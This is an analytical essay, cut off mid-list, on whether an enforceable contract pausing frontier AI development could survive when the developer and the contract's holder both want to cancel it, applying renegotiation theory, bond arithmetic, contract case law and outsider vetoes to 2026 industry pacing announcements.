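# Can an AI Pause Contract Survive When Both Sides Want to Cancel It?

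## What a pause contract is and who can cancel it

A pause contract is an enforceable agreement that requires an AI developer to stop specified frontier development when a stated trigger occurs. Frontier development means training and releasing models at least as capable as any that exist. Researchers, campaigners and AI companies have argued about pausing this work since at least 2023, but most of what companies have offered so far is a public promise, which they can take back. A pause contract gives another party a legal right to the pause, and the developer loses money if it resumes without that party's permission. Most of the difficulty in designing such a contract comes from that party's power to give permission.

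### The parts of the contract

The trigger is the condition that starts the pause. AI companies' published safety policies offer a template, which the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, described in 2024 as built on if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and it delays deployment or further development until it does. Carnegie's main example is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Nobody can test for that directly without making weapons, so evaluators use easier tests, such as questions in chemistry and biology, and a cautious developer acts when the results suggest that the capability is near. A pause contract must likewise define the danger by a test result, in words that a court or arbitrator could apply.

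The trigger in OpenAI's charter, for example, is too loose for that purpose. The company promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the charter defines neither such a project nor what counts as close. It gives only a "typical" condition, a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

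The obligation lists what the developer must stop, which might include training runs above a stated size, fine-tuning, public release, or use of a new model inside the company. The contract must also say when the pause ends. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has written that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes this line with approval. A pause that ends because the developer has fixed the problem has achieved its purpose. Cancelling a pause means ending it when the agreed conditions for lifting it have not been met.

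The holder is the party that the developer owes the pause to and that can enforce it, such as a government or an investor. The bond is the money or assets the developer forfeits if it breaks the pause. The holder may keep the bond, or it may be in escrow, where a neutral agent keeps it and pays it out only on stated conditions. A contract may also give some right to an outsider, which is a person or organization other than the developer and the holder, such as an auditor or a charity.

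### Breach, waiver, modification and mutual release

Suppose a new model fails a test, which triggers the pause, and a month later the developer wants to start its next training run anyway. There are four ways it can do this.

| | Who decides | What happens to the pause obligation | What happens to the bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | The developer alone | It stays in force, and the developer has broken it | The developer forfeits it |
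| Waiver | The holder | It stays in the contract, but the holder gives up its right to enforce it, wholly or on one occasion | The developer does not forfeit it for the conduct waived |
| Modification | Developer and holder together | It continues on new terms | It follows the new terms |
| Mutual release | Developer and holder together | It ends | It returns to the developer |

The developer loses the bond only if it breaches the contract. A larger bond therefore deters the developer from defying the holder, but not from cancelling with the holder's agreement.

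Waiver and modification can be hard for outsiders to detect. A holder may decline to act on a training run it knows about, or the two parties may move the trigger from a capability the model has to one it lacks, so that the contract remains in force but no longer requires a pause. A waiver is usually the easiest of these arrangements to reverse, because common-law courts generally let a party withdraw it for the future on reasonable notice, unless the other side has already relied on it. A developer that had spent heavily on a training run after getting a waiver would have a good argument that it had relied on it.

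Renegotiation means replacing agreed terms with new ones that every party to the contract prefers at that moment. It can produce a modification or a mutual release.

By default under contract law, the developer and the holder can cancel the pause by mutual consent, without asking anyone else or showing that the danger has passed. Some legal systems require a formal document, or something of value from each side, but two willing parties can easily meet such requirements. The people whom the pause protects, who may number in the billions, have no say unless the contract or a statute gives them one. The main exception within contract law is the third-party beneficiary, an outsider whom the law allows to enforce the contract. How far a beneficiary can stop the parties from cancelling depends on the jurisdiction and on how the contract is worded.

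### An example in figures

A single example makes the arguments about pause contracts easier to compare. The trigger has occurred, the pause is in force, and the parties face these amounts:

- B = $10 billion, the bond that the developer forfeits if it breaks the pause.
- V = $6 billion, the developer's gain from resuming development compared with staying paused, before any loss of the bond.
- G = $2 billion, the holder's gain if the developer resumes.

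The figures are invented, but their scale is plausible for the industry. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reported that in September 2026 observers expected Anthropic to seek $100 billion from a share offering at a valuation of $2 trillion. A $10 billion bond would equal half a percent of that valuation. For an investor, G is the rise in the value of its stake, and for a government it is, more roughly, the price it would put on things like military advantage or economic growth. Neither V nor G includes the harm that resuming might do to anyone else.

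Race pressure is the rise in the gain from resuming when a rival is close or ahead. It raises V because a paused developer's rivals keep training and the gaps between developers are small. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. At equal rates of progress, a developer with a three-month lead that pauses alone for six months comes back three months behind. With rivals this close, it loses more customers, staff and influence for each month it pauses than it would if the nearest competitor were years away.

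Race pressure also raises G, and for a government holder that pressure usually comes from China. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes a White House that does not want the United States to lose its edge. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei, who wants development to slow but argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. A government that reasons this way gains more from resuming development as its lead shrinks.

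There is less evidence about investors. Global markets dipped on the Monday after the largest US developers endorsed a slowdown. Olson attributes the dip to worry about whole economies that had come to depend on AI for growth. It suggests that investors in general expect to lose from a slowdown, but it doesn't measure G for an investor holding a particular contract.

V and G also tend to move together. For example, a strong new model from a rival gives the developer more reason to resume and, at the same time, gives the holder more reason to allow it.

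### What exists as of December 2026

No AI developer has publicly signed a pause contract backed by a bond, or disclosed any other binding contract to halt frontier development when a trigger occurs. The nearest signed document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, is a voluntary commitment to controls and audits (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The evidence below therefore comes from comparable agreements: loans whose terms lenders can waive, public contracts that governments renegotiate, trusts, and the AI agreements that companies and their counterparties rewrote in 2025 and 2026.

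Developers' published policies resemble a pause contract in content, since several describe a condition that would trigger a halt. In 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment, OpenAI's policy ruled out further development of any model whose risk stayed "critical" after safeguards. Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause as needed. Google DeepMind's policy let the company choose between putting work on hold and adding further protocols.

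Most such policies contain no binding duty to halt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. They measure what the documents contain, and a company may behave better or worse than its document. But whether a company has committed to pausing depends on the wording, and most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" and left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so a rival's riskier release could loosen the standard without anyone agreeing to it. Some companies had also weakened earlier commitments without clearly explaining why. Anthropic dropped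 its pause pledge in February 2026, after the study.

A company that writes such a policy can rewrite it without anyone else's consent. A California law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own policy, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. If the developer's gain, V, is $6 billion, the maximum fine for one violation is about one six-thousandth of V.

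**The coordinated pausing scheme.** The most developed proposal for a pause across companies dates from 2023, when the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published a scheme that Felstead's 2025 paper sets out in five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and withholds related research.
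3. Other developers receive notice and also pause development and deployment of similar models.
4. During the pause, developers analyze the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes only once it meets certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pause, which differ in who could cancel it. With voluntary pausing, developers commit to nothing and face only public pressure, so each can resume when it likes. Under a pausing agreement, developers sign a contract with one another, promising to commission outside tests, report failures and pause. Each developer owes these promises to the others, so under the default rule they can release one another. This is awkward because they are all competitors with their own reasons to resume work.

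The version with a mutual auditor replaces that contract with a set of separate ones. Each developer signs with the same external auditor, which tests all the models and tells every developer to pause when one model fails. The auditor becomes the holder, and it has no model of its own to train. It may still depend on the developers for its fees, and under the default rule it could release any one of them without the consent of the rest. The remaining version is a legal requirement to pause, which developers cannot cancel by agreement at all. (Felstead's own subject is antitrust law, under which a pausing agreement between competitors may be illegal.)

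In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) stresses that the letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The same summer, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a security breach involving the company's models had forced it to pause its own training (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Axios, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit on AI standards, called such temporary changes a good first step but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

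The leaders of the companies joined in on the morning of September 12, when Amodei (2026) published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Within nine hours, Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed it, by Berkowitz's account. None of them took on a duty to stop. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government.

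On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developer intends. No incident had prompted the decision. Because the leaders in the field are only a few months apart, six weeks is a real sacrifice, and the delay is better evidence of willingness to slow down than any of the September statements.

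Anthropic can still reverse this decision alone. The company has named no holder and posted no bond, so starting the run early would breach no contract. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the company's actions "voluntary and unilateral", hopes to formalize them over time, and continues to reject a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

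## The view that willing parties will always cancel the pause

A contract would stop a developer from ending a pause alone, but economists who study contracts have argued since the 1980s that a promise is weak if both parties can agree to cancel it. Two parties who can rewrite an agreement will do so whenever both gain, and outsiders can predict this when the agreement is signed. None of the papers that developed this argument is about AI, but it applies to a pause contract almost unchanged.

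### Why the size of the bond drops out

In the running example the bond, B, is $10 billion, the developer's gain from resuming, V, is $6 billion, and the holder's gain, G, is $2 billion. A developer that breaks the pause gains V and loses B:

V − B = 6 − 10 = −$4 billion

It is better off staying paused, and in general a bond prevents breach when it is larger than V.

Under a mutual release, the developer gains V and gets its bond back. It may also pay the holder a fee, F, for agreeing. The results are then:

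- Developer: V − F
- Holder: G + F

The parties' combined gain from cancelling is V + G, or $8 billion here. The fee F doesn't affect the total because one party pays what the other receives, and neither does the bond B, because nobody forfeits it. Whenever V + G is above zero, some fee leaves both parties better off, so they have a reason to cancel. A bond of $100 billion would raise the developer's loss from breach to $94 billion, but the parties would still gain $8 billion between them from a release.

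The bond can affect the fee for a release. A developer that could breach at a cost of B will not pay more than B to be released, so a $4 billion bond caps the fee at $4 billion. Once B exceeds V, the cap stays at V however large the bond is.

A holder that mildly prefers the pause will also sell a release. Suppose that resuming would cost the holder $3 billion, so that G = −3. The holder will then accept any fee above $3 billion, and the developer will pay any fee below $6 billion. A fee of $4.5 billion leaves each of them $1.5 billion better off than under the pause. With V at $6 billion, the holder will refuse every offer only if resuming would cost it more than $6 billion.

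A contract can pass that test at signing and fail it later. Suppose V is 4 and G is −5 at signing, so no fee would make both parties willing to cancel. If a rival then catches up, raising V to 6 and G to −3, the parties can share a gain of $3 billion by cancelling.

A government may have no legal power to sell a release for cash, though the developer could offer something else, such as early access to its models. Limits on payment matter when G is negative, but when G is positive the holder will agree without any payment. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, point to earlier work showing that a renegotiable contract can still bind in some situations if the parties cannot transfer value to each other.

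If resuming caused $50 billion of expected harm to the public, which V and G don't include, the developer and the holder would still gain $8 billion together by cancelling, but society as a whole would lose $42 billion.

Two parties might sign a contract that they expect to cancel because a promise can be useful before the time comes to keep it. *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1990) gives the example of a teacher who announces a test for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday they have studied, and everyone would rather skip the test. But pupils who expect the test to be cancelled don't study. A pause contract might likewise win a developer a permit, an investment or some restraint from its rivals. Once it has that benefit, the developer only loses by pausing. At signing, the developer and the holder might both sincerely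 wish that they could give up the power to renegotiate.

### Dewatripont's model of a deterred rival

The economist Mathias Dewatripont worked out the consequences for a contract whose purpose is to influence somebody outside it. In *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (Dewatripont, 1988), an established firm wants to keep a competitor out of its market and uses a contract with its own workers to do so. Events happen in this order:

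1. The firm and its workers sign a contract that promises high severance pay. The competitor can read it.
2. The competitor decides whether to enter the market. It cannot undo this decision.
3. The firm and the workers may renegotiate.
4. The firm chooses how many people to employ and how much to produce.

Severance pay makes layoffs expensive, so if the contract stays in force, the firm will keep its workforce and output high even after a competitor enters. High output means low prices, so a competitor that expects to lose money by entering will stay out.

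Now suppose that the competitor enters anyway. High output can no longer keep it out and is unprofitable, so the firm and its workers can scrap the severance terms, cut output to the most profitable level and share what they save. The competitor foresees this at step 2, so it enters. Dewatripont finds that the contract does not deter entry if the firm and the workers have the same information.

In a pause contract, the developer corresponds to the firm, the holder to the workers, and the bond to the severance pay. The audience might be a rival developer or a foreign government that would slow down if it believed the pause would last. If the audience can see that V + G will be positive when the trigger occurs, it has no reason to slow down.

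A commitment made through debt can be cancelled in the same way. A company can borrow heavily to commit itself to aggressive production, because its shareholders have reason to take bigger risks when lenders bear the worst losses. In *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments*, Fulghieri and Nagarajan (1992) model two such competitors that can buy back their debt privately just before they decide how much to produce. When a company and its lenders have the same information, the company buys back all of its debt, however much it borrowed, just as parties can agree to a mutual release whatever the size of the bond. Fulghieri and Nagarajan add that if issuing the debt costs anything and brings no other benefit, neither company will issue it. By the same reasoning, a developer and a holder who both expect to cancel a pause contract would go to the trouble of drafting it only for some other benefit,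 such as good publicity.

### When private information makes the contract hold

Dewatripont's model has a different result if only the firm knows its costs, and therefore how much it would save by cutting output. A firm that would save a lot will claim that it would save little, so that it can pay the workers less to agree. Workers who suspect this hold out for more, and some changes that would have benefited both sides never happen. High output can then survive renegotiation, and the competitor may stay away.

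Gerratana and Koçkesen, in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information*, use a small game to show which contracts survive. A newcomer loses 1 if the established firm fights it and gains 2 if the firm yields. The firm always gains from yielding, but only the firm knows whether the gain is small (say, 2) or large (say, 6). Before the newcomer decides, the firm signs a contract to pay a third party a charge if it yields.

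A charge of 7 would make the firm fight in every case. But once the newcomer has entered, a firm with the small gain can propose replacing the charge with a flat payment of 1, due whether it fights or yields. The firm then breaks its promise always to fight, yields, and comes out 1 ahead. The third party gets 1 instead of nothing, and it would get the same 1 from a firm with the large gain, so it can accept without knowing which kind of firm it faces.

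A charge of 3 is more durable. A firm with the large gain pays it and yields, while a firm with the small gain fights. The firm with the small gain would like a discount, say to 1, but a firm with the large gain would ask for the same discount instead of paying 3. The third party cannot tell the two apart, so it has good reason to refuse. The newcomer stays out as long as it thinks the chance of meeting a firm with the small gain is above two-thirds, because its expected losses then outweigh its expected gains.

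The surviving contract lets the firm out when it gains most from leaving. A pause contract built this way would set a price for resuming, say $3 billion. A developer with $2 billion to gain would stay paused, while one with $6 billion to gain would pay and resume. Race pressure raises the gain from resuming, so the developers that leave would tend to be those in the closest races.

In a pause contract, the most important thing the holder may not know is how dangerous the model is. If the holder sees every test result the developer sees, Dewatripont's negative result applies and the parties cancel whenever V + G is positive.

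Now suppose that only the developer knows whether the model is safe. Let G be +$2 billion if the model is safe and −$20 billion if it is dangerous, because the holder would bear part of the damage. The developer gains $6 billion from resuming in either case, so it always asks for a release, and the holder learns nothing from the request. If the holder puts the chance of danger at 50%, resuming costs it $9 billion on average, which is more than the developer would pay. The pause therefore stays in place even if the model is safe. The holder refuses any fee the developer would pay if it puts the chance of danger above about 36%. At 10%, the holder's expected loss is $0.2 billion, and a fee slightly above that buys the release.

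This exception to the argument is real, but several things weaken it. A developer whose model is safe has good reason to open its files and prove it, which is a legitimate way for a pause to end. A developer can also show selected results that lower the holder's estimate of the danger enough to make a deal possible. Finally, the holder's ignorance protects the pause only if the missing facts could change its mind. A government that expects a rival to build an equally dangerous model within months may want to end the pause regardless of the test results, in which case G is positive whether the model is safe or dangerous.

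Monitoring makes a pause easier to cancel. Dewatripont and Maskin show that parties may choose to observe less about each other to make renegotiation more difficult. A pause contract can't easily do this, because the holder needs test results to know that the trigger has occurred. The outside evaluators that Amodei wants to place inside AI companies would make breaches easier to catch, but if they reported to the holder, the holder would also know more, which would make a release easier to negotiate.

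The holder may also be unable to see what the developer's rivals are doing. In the 2009 paper by Gerratana and Koçkesen, the third party cannot observe the other player's move, and this alone allows a contract to survive renegotiation in one of their example games, though not in another. Similarly, an investor might refuse to release a developer from the contract if it cannot check the developer's claim that a competitor has caught up. A government with intelligence agencies is less likely to have this problem.

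Boukouras (2014), in *Renegotiation-Blocking Through Financial Claims*, proposes deliberately keeping the parties ignorant of how many people they would have to buy out. The parties print a large number of claims, each entitling its owner to compensation if they renegotiate. One of them destroys a handful without counting, and they give the rest to strangers. If the parties knew how many claims were left, they could buy them all for almost nothing, because a single unsold claim would stop the renegotiation and leave every claim worthless, so each owner would take any price above zero. Since they don't know, they can never be sure they have bought them all, and renegotiating stays too risky. The scheme suits a holder that has to sign a new agreement, but a holder with a positive G could let the developer resume and never sue, and it is unclear whether a court would treat that silence as a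 renegotiation.

### The renegotiation-proofness principle

In economics, the renegotiation-proofness principle holds that if parties can reach an outcome with a contract they later rewrite, they can also reach it with a contract they never want to rewrite. Neeman and Pavlov (2013) credit Dewatripont with introducing the principle.

*Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1988) gives a short proof for the case where one party makes all the offers. Suppose the parties sign a first contract and later replace it with a second. They could have signed the second at the start. They would not then replace the second with a third, because the party making offers would have proposed the third instead of the second if it were better for that party and no worse for the other.

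If everyone knows that V + G will be positive when the trigger occurs, then by the principle, a contract that requires a pause leads to the same outcome as one with no pause and perhaps a payment from the developer to the holder. Whether a pause contract will bind therefore depends on what the developer and the holder will want at that point, rather than on its wording.

The principle assumes that the parties can renegotiate with little expense or difficulty. *The Renegotiation-Proofness Principle and Costly Renegotiation* (Brennan and Watson, 2013) examines what changes when they can't. Legal fees are trivial next to a shared gain of $8 billion, but practical obstacles might not be. Dewatripont and Maskin point out that the possibility of renegotiation makes hard-to-reverse decisions valuable. For example, a developer that had leased its chips to someone else for two years could not restart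 a training run on the day the holder agreed to cancel the pause. Such an obstacle reduces V, so it helps only if it brings V + G below zero.

The private information that keeps a pause in place is gradually revealed as the pause goes on. Hart and Tirole (1988), in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, study long-term contracts that the parties cannot commit to leave unchanged. They find that the best such contract gives a result closely related to the standard model of a durable-goods seller who cannot commit to a price. That seller starts with a high price, learns from each refusal that the customer values the goods at less than that price, and lowers it. In a pause, a holder might similarly ask $5.5 billion for a release and be refused. It then learns that V is probably below $5.5 billion and asks for less. A six-month pause is therefore harder to protect in this way than a six-week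 one.

**The effect on safety work.** In a 1990 paper, Fudenberg and Tirole consider a worker whose effort the employer cannot see. The employer pays more for good results to encourage effort. Once the worker has done the work, but before the results arrive, tying pay to results only exposes the worker to risk. Both sides would then prefer a fixed wage, and a worker who expects the switch has no reason to make the effort. In equilibrium, the worker makes a high effort only some of the time, so the employer is unsure enough about the worker's effort to keep some pay tied to results.

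A bond that depends on how well a developer's safeguards perform has the same weakness. After the developer has built the safeguards, but before anyone knows whether they work, both parties might prefer to agree on a fixed sum instead. If the developer expects this, it will put less into the safeguards. The prospect of renegotiation can therefore weaken the safeguards even if the trigger never occurs.

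Theorists dispute how far that result extends. *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation* (Wickelgren, 2003) reports that it depends on who makes the offer, since two later papers found that the original pay scheme can survive if the worker proposes the change. *Self-Revealing Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2026) designs a contract that restores full commitment in Fudenberg and Tirole's setting without any third party. If the employer proposes new terms, the worker can secretly report this to an automated system, which tosses a coin and shows the result only to the worker. Depending on the toss, the old contract becomes better or worse for the worker, who accepts the new terms only if it has become worse. The employer therefore expects to lose by making an offer and doesn't make one.

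Attar and colleagues say that existing smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, could run the scheme. The scheme is the newest challenge to the view that parties cannot bind themselves, but it would be hard to rely on for a pause. It works only while the worker's messages stay secret, because an employer that could verify them would adjust its offer to match. A developer and a holder who both want the pause to end have good reason to show each other the messages they received from the system.

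*Commitment without reputation* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2015) extends the analysis from market entry to a wide class of games in which a player signs a contract with a third party. If the opponent can see the contract, the player gets the best result available from the strategies that survive renegotiation and that the player will follow given its private information. Renegotiation reduces the number of promises a player can credibly make, but some remain. When the parties share all their information and renegotiation costs nothing, the contract has no strategic effect, as the 2009 paper explains.

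### Whether a clause can forbid cancellation

The parties could try adding a clause that forbids them from ever changing the contract. Davis (2006), in *The Demand for Immutable Contracts*, observes that courts appear reluctant to enforce such clauses. Some law-and-economics scholars have argued that courts should enforce them, because parties would sometimes benefit from being able to bind themselves. Davis disputes the premises of that argument.

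The classic American statement comes from *Beatty v. Guggenheim Exploration Co.*, which the New York Court of Appeals decided in 1919. A mining company had sent Beatty to the Yukon to investigate claims. His contract barred him from taking an interest in any similar business and said its terms could be waived or altered only in signed writing. He bought a share in some nearby claims, and the company's president and general manager consented, but only orally. The company later bought the claims and demanded Beatty's profits, arguing that the oral consent did not count.

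Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for a 5–2 majority, ruled for Beatty on this point. "The clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other," he wrote. He gave a second reason, which would have protected Beatty even if the clause were valid. By consenting, the company had merely chosen between its remedies, which does not alter a contract. A holder that declines to collect a bond might make the same argument.

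Nearly a century later, the UK Supreme Court did enforce a clause restricting changes, in *Rock Advertising Limited v MWB Business Exchange Centres Limited* (2018). Rock rented office space in London from MWB under an agreement that required any change to be in writing and signed by both sides. Rock fell more than £12,000 behind on its payments, and the trial judge found that an MWB employee had agreed by telephone to a new payment schedule. Her boss rejected the schedule, and MWB locked Rock out. The Supreme Court held that the telephone agreement had no effect.

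Lord Sumption, joined by three other judges, reasoned that the parties had chosen how they would make changes and that the law should respect their choice. His reasoning covers only the form of a change. Lord Briggs, who reached the same result by a narrower route, wrote that no one doubts that the parties can remove such a clause by a signed variation, and he thought they could even remove it orally if they did so expressly.

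A clause of this kind would still be worth having in a pause contract, because it would make it harder for an official or an investor to release a developer informally, in a telephone call that leaves no record. Lord Sumption accepted that a party that has acted on an informal change might still be able to rely on it, if the other side clearly represented the change as valid and did more than make the informal promise itself. The clause also wouldn't stop a developer and a holder who both want to cancel, since they need only sign a document saying so.

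For that reason, most attempts to strengthen the contract involve an outsider, who might hold a veto, for example. But Dewatripont and Maskin warn that the parties can bribe a corruptible outsider.

### Whether a holder would refuse to protect its reputation

The calculation of V + G treats the pause as a single deal. A holder that expects to make many more such deals might refuse a profitable release, because agreeing once would show every later developer that it will give in. This is the main reply to the argument that willing parties will always cancel, and it can succeed with some figures.

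Suppose that a reputation for firmness is worth $1 billion a year to the holder, starting next year, and that giving in once destroys it. Let d be the value today of a dollar that the holder expects next year. It is below 1 because the holder prefers money sooner and because there may be no further dealings in which the reputation would help. The reputation is then worth d ÷ (1 − d) billion dollars:

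| Value of d | Value of the reputation | Most the holder could gain from a release (V + G) | Does the holder refuse every offer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $9 billion | $8 billion | Yes |
| 0.8 | $4 billion | $8 billion | No, it accepts a fee above $2 billion |

When d is 0.9, the holder refuses to cancel even if the developer offers its entire gain. A fairly small fall in d reverses that decision, and a race can easily cause such a fall. If a government believes that whoever builds the next generation of models will have a lasting advantage, it has little reason to protect its reputation for future pause contracts, since the outcome may be settled by then. An investor that plans to sell its stake after a share offering has a short horizon too. Race pressure also raises V and G, which makes cancelling more tempting at the same time as it makes the holder's reputation less valuable.

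The reply also works only if somebody rewards firmness. The holder's future partners are developers, and most developers would rather have a lenient holder. Promising companies might turn down money from an investor known for enforcing pauses. A government might care more about a reputation for supporting its own industry or for keeping ahead of China. The rewards would have to come from people who want pauses to last, such as voters, allied governments or insurers, and they would need to see what the holder did. They may not notice a quiet waiver, and they may excuse an open one if the holder can point to a rival's breakthrough.

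Punishing a holder that gives in is difficult for the same reason as punishing a developer. Suppose allied governments threaten to exclude any member that releases its own developers from the pause. If a member does so, the others would lose its cooperation by excluding it, so everyone may prefer to forgive it and start again. In *Relational Contracts*, which deals with agreements that rest partly on future dealings, Pearce and Stacchetti say that one challenge is working out which threatened punishments will withstand efforts to renegotiate.

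Reputation is most likely to work when the holder has many contracts, expects to remain in business for decades, publishes its decisions, and has no rival close enough to make one release decisive. A standing public body in a country several years ahead in AI could meet these conditions. The United States does not meet the last one because its lead over China is short.

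## The view that an outsider with a veto can keep the pause in force

A developer and a holder cancel a pause because they both gain and nobody who would lose has a say. One remedy is a contract that lets the developer end the pause early only if both the holder and an outsider, such as a charity or an insurer, consent.

Under Judge Cardozo's ruling, two parties cannot destroy their power to change a contract, but Davis points out that they can share it with an outsider. American and English law both let them give the outsider a right that they cannot remove without the outsider's consent, although how strong the right is depends on the wording and the court.

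### Why the parties might want a contract they cannot cancel

A developer needs a reason to give up some of its freedom by agreeing to a veto. Jolls (1997), in *Contracts as Bilateral Commitments*, argues that a commitment to keep the original contract can benefit both parties even if both later want to change it.

Davis gives the example of a software developer that agrees in March to build a retailer's website by September, in time for an October product launch. The developer quotes a price it knows is too low. In August it threatens to stop work unless the retailer pays more, and the retailer agrees because it has no time to find anyone else. If the parties couldn't change the contract, the developer would gain nothing from the low quote, and retailers could trust the prices they were offered.

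An AI developer can make the same kind of low offer with a pause. If it expects to be released from a pause contract, it can sign one without intending to pause. Governments and rivals cannot tell an insincere developer from a sincere one, so they have little reason to give either anything in return. A strong veto removes the expected release, which makes signing better evidence that the developer intends to pause.

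Few businesses seem to want such contracts. Davis found no reported case in which anyone had asked an English or American court to enforce a clause forbidding all changes to a two-party contract. This is weak evidence about pause contracts, though, because most commercial contracts exist to benefit the people who sign them. *Deregulating Contracts* (Schwartz and Sepe, 2026) argues that parties should be as free to set the rules for modifying a contract as its quantity or quality terms. But Davis saw no need to change the law, because parties can get much the same effect by bringing in outsiders.

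### The price of the outsider's consent

Let L be the amount that the outsider loses if development resumes, measured as the smallest payment that would make up for the loss. The developer and the holder have a combined gain of V + G to spend on the outsider's consent. If the outsider may accept payment, all three can gain from a release when:

V + G > L

The table applies this to the running example, with amounts in billions of dollars.

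| Outsider | V | G | L | V + G − L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about money | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 | Any payment can buy consent |
| Loses a moderate amount | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 | A payment above 5 buys consent |
| Loses a large amount | 6 | 2 | 12 | −4 | The pause holds |
| Loses a large amount, and a rival catches up | 9 | 4 | 12 | 1 | A payment above 12 buys consent |

If L is $5 billion, the developer could pay the outsider $5.5 billion. The developer and the outsider would then each be $0.5 billion better off, and the holder would be $2 billion better off. If L is $12 billion, the developer and the holder could hand over everything they gain and still be $4 billion short of covering it.

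L is the outsider's own loss, which may be much smaller than the public's. If resuming caused $50 billion of expected harm, an outsider that bore a tenth of it would have an L of $5 billion and would sell its veto for $8 billion. It would refuse that offer only if it bore, or cared about, more than 16% of the harm. Race pressure can also reduce L, because an outsider that expects a rival to release an equally dangerous model within months will think the pause prevents less harm.

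A threat can reduce the payment needed to get the outsider's consent. Suppose refusing would cost the outsider P, perhaps because a government would withdraw a license. The outsider will then consent in return for any payment above L − P. If L is $12 billion and P is $5 billion, the price falls to $7 billion, which the developer and the holder can afford. The government may spend nothing if the threat succeeds.

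A pause contract might name a charity to receive the $10 billion bond if the developer breaks the pause or the holder releases it. The developer and the holder then can't get the bond back just by agreeing with each other, but the charity receives nothing while the pause lasts. They can truthfully tell the charity that they will leave the pause in place unless it gives up its claim, and offer it $100 million to do so. The charity might bargain for more, even several billion, but if it only wants money, it has no reason to prefer the pause to a deal.

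The economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes how a third party can be paid to release someone from a commitment. In its example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. To make the lower figure credible, the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will owe $5,000 for paying more than $16,000. The seller can then find the third party and offer a modest sum to call off the bet. A contract of this kind mostly moves the negotiation to a different person, who may be harder to reach or less willing to give way.

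A charity devoted to AI safety would have an L above zero, but it might still sell. With $5 billion it could fund a great deal of safety research, and its directors might sincerely conclude that the research would prevent more harm than the rest of the pause.

### Making consent harder to buy

The simplest protection is to forbid the outsider from accepting anything in return for its consent. The size of L then hardly matters, because an outsider that would lose $1 million from a release has as much reason to refuse as one that would lose $12 billion if neither can be compensated. The ban has to cover disguised payments such as research grants, access to models and future jobs. The outsider must also owe this duty to somebody other than the developer and the holder, who would otherwise waive it. A trustee meets that condition because it owes its duties to the trust's beneficiaries. Davis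 notes that a single beneficiary can sue for a breach of trust and that a court can make the trustee give up a side payment.

Schelling suggests choosing an agent whose incentives differ from those of the person it acts for. After a car accident, an insurance company can threaten to sue more credibly than a driver, because it has to protect its reputation for later accidents. Schelling also imagines institutions whose success depends on never renegotiating. A body that held vetoes under dozens of pause contracts would damage all of them by selling its consent to cancel one. But if developers chose the body, they might prefer a lenient one, so somebody else would have to appoint it.

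An agent can also have instructions that are hard to change. Schelling's example is a buyer's agent whose board has set a maximum price and cannot meet again for several months. An outsider's charter might let it consider a release only at a yearly meeting, and that delay could be enough to keep a six-month pause in force.

**Many outsiders.** Davis's own proposal, the "representative trustee technique", spreads the veto over a large group:

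1. The contract provides that if the parties change it, whichever party benefits must pay the value of that benefit to a trust.
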